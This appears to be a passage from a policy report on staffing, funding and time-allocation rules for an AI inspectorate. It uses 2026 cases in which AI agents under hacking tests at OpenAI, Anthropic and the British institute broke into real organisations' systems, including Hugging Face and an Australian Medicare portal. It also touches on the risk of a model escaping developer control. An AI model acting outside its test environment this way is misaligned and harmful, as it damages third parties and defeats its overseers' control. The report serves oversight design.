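The NRC's fee income doesn't automatically grow with the industry either, because the agency sets its fees to recover its approved budget. An extra reactor mainly lowers the bill for the others. Fees can also make a shrinking agency look expensive, because its overheads are spread across fewer staff. This was the main reason the hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in fiscal 2026 even though the costs it covers fell.

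Another difficulty for an AI inspectorate is that it would have few companies to charge. If one of eight equal payers left, the others' bills would rise by 14%, compared with about 1% if one nuclear reactor stopped paying. A fee based on revenue would grow with the industry and be lower for small developers, but one company might then supply half the budget and threaten to leave the country. The law could limit any company's share to, say, a quarter.

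The best way to fund the body is probably a compulsory annual fee on developers, set by a formula in law, that the body can spend over several years. It should be able to keep a few months' income in reserve so that a government shutdown or late budget doesn't stop inspections. Hourly charges would suit follow-up work after a bad finding. Charging for each release would be riskier, since a developer could save money by calling a new model an update.

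### Pay and length of service

An inspectorate that can't match AI companies' pay most needs exemptions from civil service pay scales for its scarcest specialists. Britain pays its technical allowance only to technical staff, which is cheaper and easier to defend than raising everyone's salary. The Institute for Progress says the American centre could pay senior researchers above the normal ceiling under existing law.

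Bonuses work best if they keep people in the job. The FAA pays an extra $25,000 to some new inspectors in places where it struggles to recruit, if they agree to stay for three years. It can also hire inspectors on the spot, without the usual competition. Even so, it hired 338 inspectors in fiscal 2025 and lost 424. The federal resignation scheme that cut the NRC's staff that year may explain some of the losses.

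The FAA also has the advantage, which an AI body will lack, of hiring people in mid-career who can stay until they retire. Its aviation safety staff join at an average age of 46, and those in safety-critical jobs have lately retired at about 66. Many AI specialists are decades younger and expect to return to industry, so fixed-term posts are a realistic choice, but shorter terms require more posts. If each post stayed empty for six months between inspectors, and new inspectors worked at half speed for their first six months, the example's 66,000 hours would require 68 posts with inspectors staying for five years, 75 with three years and 84 with two.

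### Conflicts of interest

Inspectors who come from AI companies and expect to go back need strict rules. They should sell shares and options in any developer before they start, and not inspect their former employer's models for a year or two. They should also have to report job offers and stop inspecting a company as soon as they discuss a job there.

Rules about where inspectors can work after they leave are harder to get right. If inspectors couldn't join a company they had recently examined, those who had tested all eight developers couldn't work anywhere in the frontier industry. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. The body could pay leavers their salary for six months while they wait to join a developer. If 59 inspectors each stay for three years, about 20 would leave each year. At a salary of $195,200, paying them would cost roughly $2 million a year, which seems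 cheap for a body with a budget of over $40 million.

Outside money can also create conflicts of interest. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a foundation through which philanthropies and industry could support the federal centre's work, including fellowships for technical staff. The Institute for Progress favours the foundation as a source of talent and flexible money. But if AI developers paid for the fellows who tested their models, the centre would have much the same problem as auditors who are chosen and paid by the companies they audit. The foundation should refuse developers' money for that purpose.

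### Three people in each field

An inspection body can have enough staff overall and still have nobody who can do a particular job, so it also needs a minimum number of posts for each speciality. Two posts would probably cover holidays and illness if both were always filled, but if each is vacant 15% of the time, at least one will be vacant 28% of the time. With three posts, at least two will be filled 94% of the time. A third specialist also helps when a colleague can't inspect a former employer.

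A reasonable list of specialities would be hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control, model safeguards, developers' own security, auditing, and whistleblower law. Three posts in each of these eight fields make 24, about a third of the 69 in the example. A body with only 30 inspectors could meet this minimum and have six posts left for the busiest field.

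## How to divide inspectors' time between audits, complaints and urgent risks

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face and three other organisations, and into an Australian government health portal. In late July the British institute also lost control of its own tests. These cases are the closest so far to a practical trial of how an inspection body should divide its time.

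### The intrusions of 2026

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When a government knew | What public bodies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Warning signs in late May and on 27 June; responsibility announced on 21 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | US states told OpenAI to keep its documents; the EU sent questions in late August |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | By 30 July, when Anthropic published | The EU sent questions in late August |
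| British institute's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | The institute stopped the tests within an hour |
| Medicare portal, Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | The agency took the portal offline on 15 September |

During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, though it didn't yet know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It dated the attack in a later analysis (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*). OpenAI confirmed its part to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In its public statement,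 OpenAI (2026) didn't say when it told any government.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI never put it on the market. On 30 July, three days before the AI Office's powers took effect, Soares reported that a European association of small technology firms had called Europe's response "silence".

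OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the three organisations affected on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything (State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*).

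The British institute caused an incident of its own when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They have found no real-world harm. The institute published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

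AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The first unsanctioned actions came four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber tests. When an inspection body hears of an incident at one company, it should therefore check its own tests and ask other developers about theirs within a day or so.

### Ninety-three days in Australia

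The Australian case has the best-documented timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, which agency staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and started checking the report on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and told the country's signals intelligence agency.

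The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in on 19 September, 93 days after it happened. OpenAI's delay accounted for 84 of those days, and dividing inspectors' time differently could not have shortened it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay when he announced the breach, but he also promised to examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

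A legal deadline for developers to report incidents might have helped more than extra inspectors. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported in November that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory. The government accepted a weaker recommendation, which was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). OpenAI has since become faster at reporting. It told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

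### Where the cases disagree

Hugging Face caught its intruder without help, which supports relying on outsiders to raise the alarm. The Medicare portal and two of Anthropic's three organisations are evidence against this. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Hugging Face is probably the exception, because it is a technology company with its own security team.

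The cases also differ in how much speed mattered. The British institute had to act within the hour because its agents were still running. The Medicare agent had finished months before anyone in government heard of it. The nine days officials then took caused no known harm, although the weakness stayed open for five of those days.

Services Australia wanted to verify the report before telling others, and OpenAI had delayed its email for much the same reason. Kwon now says it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). But early notice takes up the recipient's time. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. If one inspection body received 100 such reports and spent 20 hours on each, they would take 2,000 hours.

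Older inspectorates disagree about how readily to postpone planned inspections. OSHA ranks them last, while the NRC limits how many its regions can postpone. The NRC is the better model for a body that inspects only about eight developers.

### Hours set aside in advance

An inspection body should reserve a minimum number of hours for scheduled work. OpenAI's records contained two warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders couldn't complain about alerts they didn't know existed. An auditor who asked in early July for every alert that staff had decided not to act on might have found the one from 27 June. Reserving these hours means that some complaints will wait while specialists finish an audit that may find nothing. The extra inspections in Gujarat show that inspections can often find nothing.

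Protected time should also cover checks on whether companies have fixed earlier findings. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) found in June 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective" (GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024)). ANAO reports that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. Two years later, a weekend passed before anyone tested the claims in OpenAI's email. The recommendations may not have covered that inbox, but agreeing to an auditor's advice doesn't guarantee a quick response.

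The body also needs a reserve of inspectors' time because incidents come in clusters. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and British cases all became public within a 20-day period. If 60 inspectors keep a fifth of their time free, the reserve equals 12 full-time people, or about $4.2 million a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person. In quiet months, managers can assign work that inspectors can drop at once, such as writing new tests, but they shouldn't promise the time to anyone.

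### Getting a warning to the right person

Somebody should read every complaint within one working day and decide who will deal with it. Developers' incident reports should go to a separate line that someone answers at any hour. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible, said the public inbox attracted hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*), which is a good reason to keep developers' reports out of it.

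An initial read of 200 complaints a year, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 hours. Staffing the incident line would be a greater burden, because if only 12 inspectors could judge an incident, each would be on call for more than four weeks a year.

The most severe reports should also go to a named person with the authority to open an inspection, or to a named deputy when that person is away. In Australia, nobody seems to have been responsible for telling the AI Safety Institute. A member of the minister's staff asked on a Saturday whether the agency had contacted the institute, adding that this was "probably one for early in the week". Nobody at the FDA was required to escalate the Sturgis complaint either.

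A written list of events, such as any AI agent acting outside its test environment, should determine what counts as severe. If staff's first rating determined it, the named person would never have seen the Medicare report, which staff had marked "low". A list will send some trivial cases to a busy official, but if one complaint in ten met the criteria, the official would see about 20 a year, which seems tolerable.

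### Intervals, random checks and a record of what was dropped

The body's rules should set the longest time that any developer, or any kind of risk, can go unexamined. About six weeks passed between the first signs at OpenAI in late May and the attack in July. A yearly examination on a random date would have had about a 12% chance of falling in those weeks, and a quarterly one about 46%. Inspectors would still have had to recognise the signs.

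A sensible compromise is a full inspection every year and a short check of incident and monitoring records every quarter. If each quarterly check took 80 hours, checking eight developers would take 2,560 hours a year. Setting an interval for examining each kind of risk is just as important, and would settle part of the dispute in Brussels over what the AI Office should focus on. With fixed intervals, inspectors will sometimes have to examine a developer or a risk that nobody is worried about.

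Inspectors should randomly select some of what they examine, including records of tests that ended without an alert. Random checks work well when problems are fairly common. An inspector who had drawn 20 of the British institute's 122 runs at random would have had an 85% chance of including at least one of the 10 bad ones.

Random checks are almost useless for finding very rare events. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for signs of similar intrusions into Australian government sites, KBC reported. If three transcripts in 100 million recorded a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 0.03% chance of containing one. Inspectors would need automated searches to find such cases. Random checks would still keep developers from guessing what inspectors will read, though some of the time spent on them will produce nothing.

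Whenever urgent work displaces an audit, the manager should record which audit was postponed, why, who agreed and when inspectors will do it. The note takes a few minutes. Without it, the body's time records would omit the postponed audit, which is the mistake the National Research Council warned the FAA about. If the body published these notes immediately, a developer could learn that nobody would be inspecting it for the next month, so the body should publish them only after completing the work or after a fixed delay.

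### A triage score

A body with more reports than free inspectors needs some way to rank them. A simple score multiplies severity by likelihood and by the chance of making a difference, then divides by the time left:

score = S × p × c ÷ t.

Inspectors can rank matters by S × p × c ÷ t. S is the severity of the possible harm, scored as 1 for a minor breach, 10 for serious damage to one organisation, 100 for damage to many and 1,000 for a catastrophe. The probability that the harm happens if inspectors do nothing is p, the share of the expected harm that an inspection could prevent is c, and the number of days until the harm is t, with a minimum of one. S × p × c is the harm that inspectors can expect to prevent, and dividing by t ranks matters higher when less time is left.

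All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Matter | S | p | c | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is active inside another company's systems | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| An anonymous tip says a model due out in 20 days would help someone make a biological weapon | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| A government portal has an open weakness that an agent once used | 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 |
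| A developer's quarterly risk summary is late | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.015 |
| An internal model might escape its developer's control within a year | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 365 | 0.0005 |

The first row clearly belongs at the top. The last row's position is harder to accept, because a late document scores about 27 times as high as a possible catastrophe. Most of that gap comes from dividing by time. Without the division, the document would score 0.45 and the catastrophe 0.2, and the catastrophe would move ahead if the likelihood of escape were one in a hundred rather than one in a thousand. Nobody can say which likelihood is right. It is also a matter of opinion whether a catastrophe is 1,000 or a million times as bad as a minor breach.

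Inspectors therefore shouldn't use scores alone to decide how many hours to spend on the risk of rare catastrophes. The protected minimum and the longest permitted interval should guarantee these risks some attention, however low they rank in a given week.

The 1% likelihood given to the unverified tip in the second row mostly reflects how little the inspectors know. A day of checking might show that the tip is a hoax, or it might raise the likelihood to 50% and the score to 12.5, well above the score for the active intrusion. Inspectors should briefly check every tip that would be severe if true, then use the scores to decide the order of full investigations. This lets a malicious sender waste a day of inspectors' time by inventing a severe risk.

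The score also depends on how narrowly inspectors define the matter. Services Australia's "low" rating may have been fair for the damage to one statistics portal, but the same report was evidence that OpenAI's agents were breaking into outside systems during tests. Similarly, c would be close to zero for the Hugging Face intrusion alone, because inspectors learned of it too late to prevent it. But they could still have prevented similar accidents in tests elsewhere, including those in Britain later that month.

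The formula leaves out how many hours each matter would take. Dividing the score by hours would get more done per inspector, but it would favour quick, easy cases, as OSHA's count of inspections did. Hours are probably better used only to choose between matters with similar scores.

### A month with two incidents

Suppose a body has 60 inspectors, who together work 7,000 hours a month. It sets aside 3,500 hours for audits and planned tests and 2,100 for complaints and follow-up, and keeps 1,400 in reserve. Over a year, the hours for audits and planned tests would cover the 32,000 hours of baseline inspections in the earlier staffing estimate and leave 10,000 for planned release tests. Tests at short notice would have to use the hours set aside for complaints and follow-up.

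Two incidents now arrive together, each needing 1,000 hours. The reserve covers 1,400 of the 2,000 hours, so the body is 600 short.

| What the rules allow | Audits and planned tests | Complaints and follow-up | Incidents | Work that waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No movement between shares | 3,500 | 2,100 | 1,400 | 600 hours on the incidents |
| Movement from complaints and follow-up only | 3,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 600 hours of follow-up |
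| Movement from audits only | 2,900 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 600 hours of audits |
| A limited loan from audits, the rest from follow-up | 3,150 | 1,850 | 2,000 | 350 hours of audits and 250 of follow-up |

The last option seems best. The director could borrow up to 10% of the protected hours, but would have to return them within three months and couldn't borrow again before then. If the whole shortage came out of follow-up time, inspectors might leave old findings open for months, as happened at Signature Bank. Work on complaints could continue almost as normal, since 17 complaints a month at 20 hours each take about 340 hours.

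The other rules determine which audits the director can postpone. An audit has to keep its date if the developer is near the end of the longest permitted interval between audits. The director will be tempted to drop random checks because no company is expecting them, so they should take no more than a proportionate share of the cuts. The written record would list each postponed audit with its new date.

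If one incident arrives the next month, it will use 1,000 hours of the reserve and leave 400. In that time, inspectors can do the missing 350 hours of audits and 50 hours of follow-up. They can finish the other 200 hours of follow-up the month after, provided there is again no more than one incident. If two incidents arrive that first month instead, the arrears will grow to 1,200 hours. The director should then ask for outside help and tell the legislature which duties the body can't perform.

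If 12 incidents a year arrived at random, about 26% of months would have two or more. A larger reserve of hours would help, but it would take time from audits in every quiet month. With no reserve, the body could plan 4,900 hours of audits a month, but two incidents would cut that to 2,900.

The totals can also hide shortages of particular skills. If 12 of the 60 inspectors can reconstruct an intrusion, they have 1,400 hours a month between them, with only 280 in reserve. Two incidents needing 600 of those hours each would take up nearly all their time. The body might still meet its target of 3,150 hours by auditing biology and paperwork, even if inspectors stopped examining developers' network security. It should therefore set a smaller protected minimum for each speciality, much as the NRC forbids moving effort between its cornerstones of safety.

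### Rigid shares

The objection that fixed shares will be wrong in most months is partly right, because no AI inspectorate has the data to show that half its time should go to scheduled work rather than 40% or 60%. The British institute also had to stop its cyber tests in July, and a quota that forced it to continue would have been dangerous. While a test is unsafe, an inspectorate should be able to move protected hours to other scheduled work, such as reading a developer's records.

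Ministers, journalists and frightened companies will ask for urgent work. Setting a default share of inspectors' time for each kind of work, which managers can depart from temporarily and in writing, seems a fair answer to that pressure. The alternative is to let managers decide the split each month, which works well if they resist the pressure. The body should revise the default shares every year, using its own records of delays and backlogs.

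### Gaming the rules

A developer that knows the rules can exploit them. It could bury a serious incident among dozens of trivial reports, or disclose it just after a competitor discloses one, when the reserve is already in use. Competitors could also file complaints about each other worded to match the list of severe events.

Keeping the rules secret would prevent some of this, but nobody outside the body could tell whether it had broken them. The body can publish the share of time for each kind of work, the deadlines and the longest intervals between inspections, while keeping back the inspection dates, the random selections and how much of the reserve is left. A company visited once a year on a random date can still relax after the inspectors leave, so the body should give every developer some chance of a second visit in the same year.

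### When urgent risks should win

The most serious objection to reserving a share of inspectors' time for audits is that an audit can always be postponed, while an AI agent loose on the internet needs an immediate response. If inspectors can stop harm that is happening now, they should leave an audit to do it, even if this cuts into the reserved time.

However, most of the 2026 intrusions were over before any government heard of them, so inspectors could have investigated them but not stopped them. The urgent work in such a case is to make sure that similar tests have stopped and that the company keeps its logs, which might take the first 100 hours of a 1,000-hour investigation. Giving those hours absolute priority in both incidents would use 200 hours of the reserve. Inspectors can weigh the other 1,800 against complaints and audits as usual. This depends on inspectors judging correctly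 that the danger has passed, so they should treat it as continuing until they have evidence that it has stopped.
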